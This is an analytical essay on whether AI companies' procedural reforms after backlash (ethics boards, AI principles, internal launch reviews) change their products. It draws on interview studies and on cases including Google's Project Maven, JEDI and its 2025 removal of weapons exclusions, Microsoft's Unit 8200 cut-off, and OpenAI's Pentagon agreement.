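# Do procedural reforms after public backlash change what AI companies ship?

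## What counts as a procedural reform, and what would show that it changed a product?

A procedural reform is a change in how a company makes decisions, such as a new council, board, policy or review step, not a change in the product it sells. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) have adopted many such reforms since the late 2010s, often after a backlash, meaning anger from the public, staff, customers or politicians at something a company did or planned. Green (2021), in *Technology Ethics in Action*, ties the trend to a series of scandals. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that an algorithm used in US criminal courts wrongly marked Black defendants as future criminals at twice the rate of white defendants. In 2018 the press revealed that the firm Cambridge Analytica had harvested the data of millions of Facebook users for political advertising. Technology companies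 responded with ethics boards and statements of principle, and other organisations wrote principles too. Of 36 prominent sets of AI principles that Green cites, two appeared in 2014 and sixteen in 2018.

It is hard to establish whether the reforms changed what the companies shipped, because a scandal tends to produce the reform and the product change together, and the company has an incentive to credit the reform for the change.

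### Four kinds of reform, and what counts as an outcome

Companies give up very different amounts of control in what they call reforms. An advisory body makes recommendations that the company may reject. The external council that Google announced in March 2019 and dissolved nine days later would have been one. A board with binding authority makes decisions that the company has committed to carry out. The best-known is Meta's Oversight Board, in which outside experts rule on disputed posts. A published policy commits the company to certain principles or procedures. For example, frontier developers, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish safety frameworks that state what risks they test for and what they will do at given danger levels. A launch review is an internal check that a product or model must pass before release.

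A reform's label alone is a poor guide to its effect. A body with binding authority can decide only the matters that the company hands over. The legal scholar Elettra Bietti, also writing in *Technology Ethics in Action*, objects that Facebook (now Meta) stayed free to develop its News Feed algorithms as it liked while the board dealt with individual posts. An advisory body can have a large effect if managers habitually follow its advice. Launch reviews that staff may skip before a deadline have little effect.

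An outcome change is an observable difference in what a company launches, delays, alters, restricts or withdraws. For example, the company might release a model two months late, make a chatbot refuse certain requests, close a feature to users under 18, or stop selling a tool to the police. New principles, new hires, staff training and a tally of completed reviews are not outcome changes, though any of them may lead to one.

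Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026) covers almost 3,000 companies in 11 sectors, not only AI developers. Only 12% reported a policy that ensures human supervision of AI systems, and 7% evaluated the human rights impact of the AI they use, according to Digital Watch's *Responsible AI gaps highlighted in UNESCO and Thomson Reuters Foundation report*. Counting policies doesn't show whether anyone ever switched off a system because of one.

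### How rules and work come apart

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) explains why an organisation's work can diverge from its rules. Organisations adopt many offices and procedures because society regards them as proper, whether or not they help with the work. This brings legitimacy, which in turn brings resources and a better chance of survival. But a standard procedure often fits the actual job badly, and close inspection would put the mismatch on record. So the organisation keeps the procedure but weakens its connection to the work, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Managers leave goals vague, delegate judgement to professionals and avoid collecting data on results. Hospitals, in their example, treat patients but try to ignore information on cure rates.

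People in such organisations need not be lying. Meyer and Rowan stress that they generally assume good faith in one another, which lets the arrangement run with so few checks. A council of serious people who deliberate carefully is therefore weak evidence about the product.

Their list of ways to cope when appearance and work conflict also includes promising reform. They thought this only a partial solution, because an organisation that promises a proper structure in the future admits that its present one is defective. After a scandal a company has little left to admit, which may be why such promises are so common then.

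Decoupling is most likely where outsiders cannot easily judge the output. Meyer and Rowan note that customers and governments can inspect cars one by one, but that nobody can discredit a high school graduate as easily. AI products fall between these cases because anyone can test a released chatbot, but almost nobody outside the company can see the version it held back or learn why it did so.

Lauren Edelman, a scholar of law and organisations, found something similar in US employers' response to the Civil Rights Act, which banned discrimination without clearly defining it. Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* (2024), a podcast episode on Edelman's work, identifies three features of a law that leave firms to work out compliance for themselves, often by creating new offices: ambiguous terms, rules about procedure, and weak enforcement. Edelman (2016), in *Working Law*, found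 that judges came to infer fair practice from the presence of an antidiscrimination policy or training programme, without examining whether it worked. This is symbolic compliance, in which having the structure is treated as obeying the law. Edelman grants that the policies were some progress, though far less than their near-universal adoption would suggest. Krawiec, in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, found little evidence in other branches of US law that internal compliance structures reduce forbidden conduct.

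The argument applies fairly well to AI companies, because "fair", "safe" and "responsible" are no clearer than "discrimination", and a company that polices its own voluntary policy faces weaker enforcement than an employer that its staff can sue.

### Ethics washing and ethics bashing

Critics of the technology industry use the blunter term "ethics washing", by analogy with greenwashing, for professing a commitment to ethics without acting on it. Green's definition adds a purpose, which is to defuse criticism and resist government regulation. Because purposes are hard to observe, *How Can We Know if You are Serious?* (Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade, 2025) defines the term by conduct alone. A company is ethics washing if it signals a commitment and does not behave accordingly. A reform's effect can also differ from the motive behind it. For example, a company may create a board chiefly to look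 responsible, which is legitimacy signalling, and then find that the board blocks a launch.

Biddle and colleagues concentrate on the symbolic ethics office, one that advertises ethical aims and changes nothing. Such an office lacks power, which they define, following the political scientist Robert Dahl, as the ability to influence others to do what they would not otherwise do. They say an office has power if it helps the company cope with uncertainty, if nobody else could easily do its job, and if its work is so closely connected to other units' work that closing it would disrupt the whole company. Many real offices do not meet the last condition. Several technology companies have shut down ethics teams with no apparent disruption, and Biddle and colleagues take this as evidence that the teams were never central.

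They concede that a powerless office could do some good, for instance if a researcher reads one of its flyers and reconsiders. A powerful office may still fail because it is too small for the company it watches, waives its own review when a deadline is near, or helps to cover up misconduct.

*Do AI Chatbot Firms Practice What They Preach?* (Moreno and Aaronson, 2025) found significant gaps between rhetoric and practice at the companies behind ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. This finding supports a charge of ethics washing in the behavioural sense, but does not show whether the companies would have behaved worse if they had professed nothing.

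Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, uses "ethics bashing" to name the mistake of dismissing all talk of ethics in technology as theatre. Critics who set "ethics" against "law" or "justice" reject moral reasoning they already use, because calling a council a sham, or asking whether a company was right to drop a product, involves a moral judgement that needs reasons. The philosopher Edward Harcourt (2026) raises a related worry in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, warning that criticism of AI can obscure people's own responsibility for the values these systems embody.

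Bietti finds that many of the companies' internal efforts remain a façade, largely because the company keeps the final decision, but allows that there are exceptions. Finding any exceptions requires examining reforms one at a time.

### What would the company have done anyway?

Suppose that within two weeks a company launches a product, faces an outcry, withdraws the product and announces an ethics board. The outcry, not the board, caused the withdrawal. Crediting a reform with a change requires knowing what the company would have done without the reform, which nobody can observe directly.

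In June 2020 IBM announced that it would stop offering general-purpose face recognition software, a sharp departure from its long-standing position. Bietti attributes the decision to political pressure after the death of George Floyd in Minneapolis, rather than to IBM's internal ethics processes, which an observer might have credited.

Backlash is only one of the rival explanations for a change in a product. A new law may forbid the product, or managers may expect a ban because a bill is before parliament. A lawsuit may make the product too expensive to defend, or end in a settlement that requires the change. Running costs may exceed revenue. The product may not work, in which case a statement about responsibility is less embarrassing than admitting failure. Competition may lead a company to abandon a product because a rival's is better, or to rush out one that its own reviewers wanted to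 hold.

Backlash and reform can also work together. Biddle and colleagues argue that an ethics office gains power when consumers, governments or hard-to-replace staff put pressure on the company, because managers then need someone who can keep them out of trouble. In that situation, the office helps steer the company's response, perhaps toward a tighter restriction or a later launch than managers would have chosen by themselves under the same pressure. The office deserves credit only for that difference.

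A reform such as a new council may even have a negative effect if it calms the public and lets the company escape a law or boycott that would have changed the product more. Green and Bietti both suspect that corporate ethics works this way. This is plausible but very hard to prove, because no one can observe what would have happened without the reform.

### Five tests

No single observation settles what caused a change. Five questions narrow it down.

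One test of an oversight body's influence is whether the company consulted it before deciding. A board that first learns of a launch from news reports cannot have shaped it. Biddle and colleagues suggest asking whether projects need the ethics office's approval, whether the office can refuse it, and whether it ever does. A record without refusals is ambiguous, because developers may drop proposals they expect the office to refuse. For a written policy, the equivalent test is whether it was already in force and whether the people deciding applied it.

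One test of whether a reform changed a product is whether the company acted against its commercial interest. If a change also saved money or avoided a fine, profit is enough to explain it without the reform. Holding back a popular model while rivals release theirs is better evidence. But commercial interest includes reputation, so withdrawing a model during a boycott may be profitable. This strict test will also miss some real effects, such as when a reviewer catches a defect that the company is glad to fix.

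The evidence that a product changed is in its release dates, default settings, terms of sale and behaviour when someone tests it. A company that reports only how many reviews it completed hasn't shown such a change, much as Meyer and Rowan's hospitals provide plenty of treatment but have no figures on cures.

One test is whether an outsider confirmed the change, though outsiders can check the wrong thing. The judges Edelman studied looked for the policy instead of its effect, and Meyer and Rowan expected organisations to turn inspection into a ceremony. A useful outsider examines the product or the internal record of the decision, and can publish without the company's permission. Insiders know more but often cannot speak. In a 2024 open letter that Biddle and colleagues cite, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that confidentiality agreements barred them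 from voicing concerns to anyone but the companies.

One test of a reform is whether the change lasts. A company can restore a feature once public attention fades, or keep a review process but stop acting on its findings. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026) compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, and examines the second case, in which oversight formally remains but loses practical authority over deployment. Whether a change lasts may also depend on where the pressure comes from. In *Enforcement of Civil Rights Law in Private Workplaces*, Kalev and Dobbin found that government compliance reviews seemed more able than lawsuits to bring lasting change in organisations, though the effect depended on the regulatory climate.

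Some of these questions matter more than others. If the product did not change, there is no change to attribute to the reform. If the company consulted the body only after deciding, the body deserves very little credit for the decision. Favourable answers to all five questions would not prove that the reform changed the product, but they would make other explanations much less plausible.

### An invented example

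In a hypothetical example, a company sets up an advisory board after a scandal to recommend changes to its products. Over three years the board makes 100 recommendations, and the company reports adopting 70. In a press release, the company would put the board's success rate at 70%.

According to its planning documents, the company had already scheduled 40 of those 70 changes before the board raised them. It made the other 30 because the board asked, but later reversed 10 of them. The board therefore produced 20 lasting changes, which is 20% of what it recommended and about 29% of the adoptions the company reported.

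Anyone who ranked boards by the headline rate could also pick the wrong one. Imagine a second board, at another company, that asks for harder things:

| | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 100 | 100 |
| Reported as adopted | 70 | 25 |
| Of these, already planned | 40 | 0 |
| Of the rest, later reversed | 10 | 0 |
| Lasting changes attributable to the board | 20 | 25 |

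The second board has the larger effect, with a headline rate of 25%. A board could reach 100% by recommending only what the company already planned to do.

Twenty is an estimate. It is too high if a regulator was demanding some of the same changes, and too low if the board sped up some of the 40 or if product teams quietly dropped plans they expected the board to condemn. The subtraction also depends on the figure of 40, which comes from the company's own planning documents, and outsiders usually see only the 100 and the 70.

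## How does an ethics or safety review affect a launch decision inside a company?

Outsiders rarely see a company's planning documents, so most of what researchers know about internal review comes from interviews with the people who do it. These reviewers can generally find and measure a problem but cannot make anyone fix it before launch. Reviews have more influence when a lawyer backs the reviewers, when senior executives do the reviewing, or during a scandal at the company.

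The job is recent. Silicon Valley companies began hiring for it after years of largely fruitless outside pressure. *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) calls the people who hold it "ethics owners", because in corporate language whoever is responsible for a project "owns" it. After talking to them, Metcalf and colleagues concluded that the industry's new commitment to ethics might be absorbed by three older ones: meritocracy, technological solutionism (the belief that social problems have technical fixes) and market fundamentalism (the belief that markets produce the best results). According to *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), some companies told these staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" rather than look for harmful bias. *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (Rakova and colleagues, 2021) found that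 nobody was clearly accountable for decisions and that companies chose ethics projects haphazardly, in reaction to events.

Two later studies examined ethics work closer to product development. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours observing talks, conferences and webinars. For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight companies between February and July 2023. Eighteen of them were at companies with at least 80,000 employees.

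Both groups of interviewees selected themselves. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. It is hard to tell which way this biases the results, because people who left in frustration may be keen to talk, and people who helped to stop a product may have signed an agreement never to mention it. Most of the interviews also took place before or during the first rush to release generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code), so they are partly out of date.

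### When reviewers find out

A product usually begins as a proposal from a product team, whose manager sets its priorities and schedule. A reviewer who hears about the proposal this early can still influence what the team builds. Ali and colleagues' interviewees had their best experiences at this stage, but teams often came to them only after training the model, shortly before deploying it. By then, a request for better training data would mean missing the launch date. One of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees had adapted by focusing on fixes that a team could still make that late.

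Where no rule requires teams to report new products, reviewers rely on contacts in product teams, whom they lose when the company reorganises. An intern told Ali and colleagues about having three bosses in three months. A manager who tried to track launch dates told Ahlawat and colleagues that product teams sometimes kept them secret. Other teams see no need for a reviewer. A director at a large technology company said he had never had to consult its fairness team, although academics had repeatedly criticised the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

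The companies with more established ethics programmes had a fixed release procedure, with several checkpoints and named people who approved each stage. At one company, the ethics review was "just another thing that teams have to go through", alongside the privacy, accessibility and security reviews. Product teams knew it was coming, so they had to think about harms earlier. This may have changed the products in ways that a count of refused launches would not show.

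### What they are allowed to see

A reviewer needs documents, data and a working version of the product. One interviewee in Ahlawat and colleagues' study worked with product teams that would not give reviewers the same interface customers would use, so the only way to audit the product properly was to write custom scripts that scraped its outputs. Other interviewees found that nobody fully understood a model because its original developers had left. Where the company required documentation before release, senior leaders seemed to read it closely, and sometimes asked whether a team had cherry-picked its data.

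Even a good measurement is a weak reason to delay a launch if nobody has defined what counts as failing. When ethics staff introduced engineers to tools that compare a model's performance across demographic groups, the engineers asked what score they had to reach, 80% or 85%. Often neither the law nor the company had set one.

### Who can say no

One company brought in an applied scientist three months before a major launch. The scientist was told to do their best, but was also told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." The company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, but these did not give the reviewer a veto.

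Reviewers usually got a compromise. In one case, an ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs in a generative AI product. The product team saw that functionality as a selling point and kept it, but accepted the more cautious recommendations for other parts of the system. Ahlawat and colleagues call the general result "minimum viable ethics", after the "minimum viable product", the most basic version a company is willing to release. Many of their interviewees could not say much about how product teams reached their final decisions, which limits what the study can show about how much influence reviewers had.

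Ethics staff tend to assume that product managers hold the power, and some think they should. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewed 25 product managers in the United States and surveyed 303 people in product-related jobs in several countries. Google funded the research, and a large Californian technology company circulated the call for interviewees. The managers, however, mostly saw themselves as upholding standards their superiors had set, and some assumed that another team had already dealt with ethics. One was "just trusting" that colleagues had approved the product. If engineers and ethics staff leave the decision to the product manager, who leaves it to someone higher up or to another team, a product can pass through a long review without anyone having considered whether to stop it.

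Lawyers are the exception. One interviewee told Ahlawat and colleagues that if a single lawyer says regulation requires a change, no amount of executive disagreement matters. But the researchers deliberately left legal and policy teams out of their sample, so they did not interview the people their interviewees described as most able to force a change. When a lawyer forces a change, much of the credit belongs to the law, though the company might have overlooked the problem if no reviewer had raised it.

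Outside auditors have had similar trouble. In a survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, cited by Ali and colleagues, 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that the client did not implement. Ahlawat and colleagues suggest a useful internal measure, which is how often the company approves an update that exceeds the limit on a bias metric.

### Who pays for a delay

The product team is the first to bear the delay and expense that a review can cause. Ali and colleagues found that leaders set launch dates to meet investors' expectations, and that product managers resisted recommendations likely to delay a launch. If nobody had set aside money to collect new data or relabel old data, ethics staff tried to persuade the team to pay for it from the project's budget. Promotions also depend on launches. A product manager told Smith and colleagues that stopping people from shipping,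 without telling them how to proceed, was a disaster for the company.

The reviewer also takes a risk. One left his employer because he expected to have to blow the whistle if a problem surfaced near a launch, with no protection and too little seniority to make the decision himself. Another, an intern at a company that made its money from user engagement, had to look for proof that the company would lose more by leaving a feature alone than by slowing it down, and never found any. This standard is very hard to meet because the quarter's figures include the cost of a delay, but the harm it prevented isn't recorded anywhere.

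So reviewers bargain over timing, asking for the essential fixes before release and spreading the others over later versions. Some of the postponed problems then become public. Interviewees at different companies told Ahlawat and colleagues that staff had known before release about generative AI faults that later dominated the news.

### More control during a scandal, and afterwards

After a scandal, managers who dismissed a risk as hypothetical can read about it in the press and see the harm in leaving the product alone. Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics teams then get more control over product decisions than usual. Their companies ask them to act fast and let them do what they think necessary. One interviewee said the team could be "more heavy-handed in how we fix the model". Ethics teams also get more control in tense periods such as elections, before anything has gone wrong. This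 fits Biddle and colleagues' argument about outside pressure.

The extra control is temporary, but Ahlawat and colleagues argue that the changes made during a crisis last longer than the authority to make them. In one example, an engineer built a way to distinguish kinds of sensitive content during high-risk periods, which led to a broader project on sensitive content. This is only one example, and the same study contains less encouraging ones. Teams build crisis tools quickly for a particular system, so other teams cannot easily reuse them. Product teams sometimes respond to bad press without asking the ethics staff, and then tend to choose a superficial fix.

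The reviewers may not last either. Several of the interviewees lost their jobs in layoffs, some before the study began and others after their interviews. At one company a senior ethics employee was laid off, and a colleague continued some of the work as a volunteer. Ahlawat and colleagues connect such cuts with economic pressure, which makes companies more likely to cut work that seems optional. Neither they nor Ali and colleagues followed a team from before a scandal until well after it, so we don't know how much control usually survives. My guess is that control is most likely to survive if the company makes the review compulsory while executives still care. Ahlawat and colleagues found release checks that began as voluntary and became compulsory with leaders' support, though they do not say whether a scandal prompted the change.

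### Reviews have become more routine

Deng and eight co-authors reviewed 161 studies of AI practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. Five of the nine work at Microsoft Research. In the early studies, developers who tested whether a model treated groups unfairly often did so because of a public incident or because one employee insisted. Studies since 2023 describe established testing procedures, required checklists, internal audits and, at leading firms, risk thresholds that a tool must meet before deployment.

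Reviewers have gained much less bargaining power. More than 120 of the 161 papers, old and new, report that companies often give this work lower priority than other AI development. Many describe leaders resisting it when it would cost money or delay a launch. The literature review cannot show how often launches were delayed despite this resistance, because its sources are mostly interviews and surveys. Only two of the papers report controlled experiments.

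The survey by Smith and colleagues has a similar gap, because delaying a product was not one of the eight practices it measured, although they class delay among the actions that need organisational support. About 80% of respondents said they had adopted at least one responsible practice, most often protecting private data (47%). Only 25% had audited a generative AI tool, and 14% had tested one by attacking it. The odds of such attack testing were about 14 times higher where the employer had a policy on generative AI. The policy may not have caused the testing, since a company that takes the risks seriously may well introduce both.

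### Products that internal reviewers stopped

The public normally doesn't find out when a company abandons a product in review. The best exceptions are in Reuters' *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021). The heads of AI ethics at Google, Microsoft and IBM told Reuters about decisions by their internal committees, which the companies had set up in 2017 and 2018 as public and political scrutiny of AI grew.

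In September 2020 Google's cloud business considered building a system to help a financial firm decide whom to lend to. It expected AI credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year. In October a committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers voted unanimously against the project, because a system trained on past lending could repeat past discrimination. The committee also ruled out all other deals involving creditworthiness until someone solved the problem. In the same year a company-wide panel of senior executives and engineers held back new Google services for reading emotions, partly because facial expressions mean different things in different cultures.

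Microsoft restricted the sale of software that could imitate a person's voice from a short sample. The software might help people with impaired speech, but also people who make political deepfakes. An internal panel debated it for more than two years and consulted the company's president. Microsoft fully released it in February 2021, on condition that the company verified the speaker's consent and trained staff approved each purchase. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a board of about 20 department leaders at IBM refused a client who wanted face recognition customised to spot fevers and face coverings. The board thought manual checks would be enough and would intrude less on privacy.

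Google's lending decision is the strongest of these cases. The committee acted before the company had committed to the deal, and gave up a market that the business wanted to enter. But lending is heavily regulated, so a cautious lawyer might have stopped the deal too. The accounts also come from executives with an interest in showing that their committees work, and Reuters does not report how many proposals they approved. Even so, a unanimous vote against a potentially lucrative line of business is hard to explain as just for show.

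Unlike most of the reviewers in the interview studies, the members of these committees already had authority in the company before they joined. Reuters describes them as executives and other leaders. Google's lending committee also reviewed deals at the proposal stage, when refusing meant giving up a prospect rather than a finished product. Critics told Reuters that such committees cannot be truly independent. They are right, but the members' seniority, which compromises their independence, may also give them the power to refuse.

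### What a board would need to stop a launch

The usual way to address a review's lack of independence is to create an outside board. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) set out the choices a company faces in creating one: its responsibilities, legal form and members, how it makes decisions, whether those decisions are binding, and what information and other resources it has. They reasoned from existing boards and did not test which designs work.

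To affect a launch directly, a board needs the job of reviewing releases. It might instead advise directors on strategy, interpret the company's principles or protect whistleblowers without ever considering a particular product. It also needs to meet often enough to review a product before launch. Google's short-lived external council planned four meetings a year and Axon's ethics board held two official ones, while the product teams in Ahlawat and colleagues' study worked towards goals between two weeks and three months away. A board on such a schedule could miss a product's whole development unless it can call extra meetings itself. Schuett and colleagues warn that a board that meets only at the company's request cannot respond properly to an emergency.

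An ethics board's legal form determines how far its decisions can bind the company. A board set up as a separate organisation can sign a contract that obliges the company to follow its rulings, though the company could still break the contract and accept the legal consequences. The contract might also let the company's directors overrule the board, for instance by a majority as large as the board's own. An internal board can hardly bind the company, and management can dissolve it. When Schuett and colleagues wrote, Meta's Oversight Board was the only ethics board with binding powers, and those powers did not cover product launches. Schuett and colleagues expect many companies to oppose a stronger board because it would take power from them.

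An independent board has more difficulty getting information than an internal one. Employees on an internal board know whom to ask, whereas outsiders depend largely on what the company gives them. The company can withhold a document, send it late or bury the important part in a long report. Schuett and colleagues recommend that a board combine several sources, including trusted employees and internal auditors. Senior members also help because they can more easily obtain information and get managers to listen, which is especially important if the board can only advise.

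Members of a board without a veto can still put outside pressure on the company by publishing their objections or resigning. Neither helps much if they learn of a product too late. For example, Axon announced plans for Taser-equipped drones without consulting its board, and nine of the eleven members resigned.

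## Did AI principles and advisory councils change which military work companies accepted?

Military contracts are easier to study than ordinary product launches because a company either signs or declines, and the decision usually becomes public. Google has the longest record. In 2018, staff protests ended its work on one military project, and the principles it then adopted may have helped keep it out of a second. It removed the principles that restricted military work in 2025, and in 2026 it signed a classified contract that legal experts consider more permissive than OpenAI's.

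### Project Maven

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that began by using AI to identify objects in drone footage. Google joined in September 2017, as part of a push by Diane Greene, then head of its cloud business, to sell to the US government, according to Bloomberg's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Google worked under another contractor, ECS Federal, an arrangement that The Intercept (2018) described as an attempt to conceal Google's role. Executives played down the contract, saying it was worth $9 million, but the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year.

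Thousands of employees signed a petition against the project in April 2018, and some resigned the next month, as Kelleher (2018) recounted in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. On 1 June, Greene told staff that Google would let the contract expire in March 2019, and reportedly cited the backlash. Six days later, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published the company's AI Principles.

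Google decided to end the contract before the Principles existed, so they cannot have caused that decision, and the credit belongs to the protest. Google also gave up a line of business that its managers wanted, though it had a commercial reason to keep its engineers happy because it depends on them and they are hard to replace.

The Pentagon lost Google as a supplier but continued Project Maven. Firstpost's *Google to not renew contract with the US military for Project Maven* noted that the programme already had several subcontractors, and Google kept working on it until its contract expired. In March 2019 The Intercept reported that Google had told staff the next contractor would run some of the work on Google's ordinary cloud computing service. Palantir, a data analysis company with long-standing military ties, later became Maven's main supplier, and in 2024 it won a contract for the programme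 worth up to $480 million. The protest changed what Google's engineers built and may have slowed the Pentagon down, but it did not stop the military from getting the technology.

### What the Principles ruled out

Google's *AI Principles* listed four kinds of application that the company would not pursue. One was weapons and other technologies whose principal purpose is to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people". Another was surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, and a third was anything that contravenes international law and human rights. The remaining exclusion covered technology likely to cause overall harm, but Google would still go ahead if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

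This wording left a lot of military work open. A cloud service or a language model has no single principal purpose, so selling one to an army did not obviously break the rule on weapons. Pichai said that Google would continue to work with the military in areas like veterans' health care and search and rescue. But he did not specify how Google would be accountable for keeping to the Principles, as CBS News noted in *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*.

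It is hard to tell whether the Principles would have ruled out even Maven, since Google had described its part in the project as non-offensive. Google told The Verge in 2018 that it would not have taken part if the Principles had already been in force, but this was easy to say because it had just given up the contract.

JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, is the most likely example of a contract that Google gave up because of the Principles. Google dropped out of the bidding in October 2018. Alex Turner, a research scientist who later resigned from Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, attributes the withdrawal to the Principles in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026). Google said at the time that it could not be sure the work would fit the Principles, and that it lacked government certifications that parts of the contract required. The missing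 certifications might have been enough on their own to make Google withdraw.

Google added that it would have bid for some of the work if the Pentagon had been willing to use several suppliers. In December 2022, with the exclusions still in place, Google won a share of JEDI's successor, a contract worth up to $9 billion that the Pentagon split among four companies. The two decisions are consistent, because a company that shares a contract can decline individual tasks. The Principles may have affected which tasks Google took, but outsiders have no way to check. The Principles plausibly contributed to Google's decision to abandon its JEDI bid, but four years later it was doing much the same kind of business.

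The Principles also did not prevent Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion agreement that Google and Amazon signed in 2021 to provide cloud services to Israeli public bodies. According to Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, the terms bar both companies from shutting down their services in Israel or denying them to particular government entities. Google has said that it does not aim this work at secret or especially sensitive military tasks involving weapons or intelligence. That is hard to reconcile with Biddle (2026), who writes in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Nimbus supplies advanced AI tools to Israel's military and top weapons manufacturers. In either case, Google had given up the simplest way to enforce its Principles, which is to cut off a customer who breaks them.

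The Principles still had some effect. Google's internal committees, which worked under the Principles, refused the lending project in 2020, for example. But that project was a proposal to build a particular system for a known purpose, while most of Google's military business consisted of general-purpose services, which the exclusions barely covered.

### Nine days of outside advice

In March 2019 Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC), a group of eight outsiders to discuss hard questions raised by its AI work, such as face recognition. The members included Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, and the head of a drone company. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove James over her statements about transgender people and immigrants. One member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google dissolved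 the council nine days after announcing it, saying it would go "back to the drawing board".

The council never met, so it had no effect on any contract. Even if it had survived, it probably would not have affected military work much, because Google had given it no authority over contracts and it would have depended on the company to bring it deals in time. Critics of the drone executive's appointment reasonably worried about conflicts of interest, but the council's lack of a defined role in any decision was the larger obstacle.

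ATEAC is also a case of backlash ending a procedural reform. The employees who signed the petition wanted different members, but Google dissolved the council.

### The exclusions disappear

*Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025) reported that all four exclusions were still on Google's website on 30 January 2025. On 4 February Google published new principles without them. Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, explained the change in a blog post. Computer Weekly quoted them as saying that there was a global competition for AI leadership in a complex geopolitical landscape, and that democracies should lead in AI. They wanted companies and governments that shared democratic values to work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

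The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US campaign group, saw the change as a broken promise. Its *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) cited a Wired report that Google had replaced the exclusions with vague language that would allow military and surveillance uses. The two readings are compatible. Google may sincerely have believed that democracies needed its help, and acting on that belief also opened a growing market to it.

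Hassabis later told staff that the principles had not changed. Turner replies that removing a list of prohibitions necessarily changes them. Turner is right about the text, though Hassabis had a point about what Google does in practice. The 2018 document already contained the test Google now applies, whether the benefits substantially outweigh the harms, as part of its exclusion on overall harm. The revision turned that test from one of four rules into the general rule. Google had also been selling cloud services to the Pentagon and Israel for years by then.

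Under a flat prohibition, an employee who objects to a weapons project needs to show only that it is a weapons project, while under a balancing test the employee has to win an argument with colleagues who want the contract about whether its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Frontier developers have made similar revisions to their safety frameworks.

### Microsoft and the Israeli intelligence unit

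Microsoft cut off a military customer in 2025 after journalists gave it evidence its own checks had missed. In May, after staff protests, the company said a review had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza, but admitted that it could not see what customers did on their own servers. In August, The Guardian, working with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft's standard terms already prohibited using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

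After the article, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct another review. In September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the article, including the use of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The reviewers examined Microsoft's own business records but not the customer's data, which the company said it would not open for privacy reasons.

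The cut was narrow. Microsoft kept its other business with the Israeli military and said its cybersecurity work for Israel would continue. The surveillance may well have continued too. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had moved the recordings out of the Dutch data centre within days of the original article and, according to intelligence sources, planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud.

The cut was a real change in what Microsoft supplied, and an existing Microsoft rule gave the company grounds to make it. But that rule had been in force the whole time the unit was storing the calls, and the earlier review had not led Microsoft to enforce it. A detailed public accusation made the difference in August. The second review deserves some credit, because Microsoft used it to confirm the facts and decide which services to disable. In November 2025 Microsoft created a channel for employees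 to report suspected misuse of its technology and promised closer checks before signing sensitive contracts. Those reforms came too late to explain the cut, though they could affect later contracts.

Google would have found it harder to do the same to an Israeli customer under Nimbus, which bans it from denying services to particular government entities. A company that wants its principles to apply after a sale has to secure the right to stop serving the customer before it signs the contract.

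### OpenAI's amended agreement

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. Biddle (2026) reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that the companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting". Early in 2026 the Pentagon sought to use the companies' models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its prohibitions on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The administration told government agencies to phase out Anthropic's products and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic challenged that designation in court.

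On 27 February OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company had reached its own agreement with the Pentagon and said it contained the same two prohibitions. The wording OpenAI published the next day looked weaker. It permitted all lawful purposes, and it barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, a phrase that did not clearly cover data the government buys from commercial brokers. OpenAI employees publicly questioned the deal, and some customers cancelled their ChatGPT accounts and moved to Anthropic's Claude, which rose to first place in Apple's App Store, according to The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract*.

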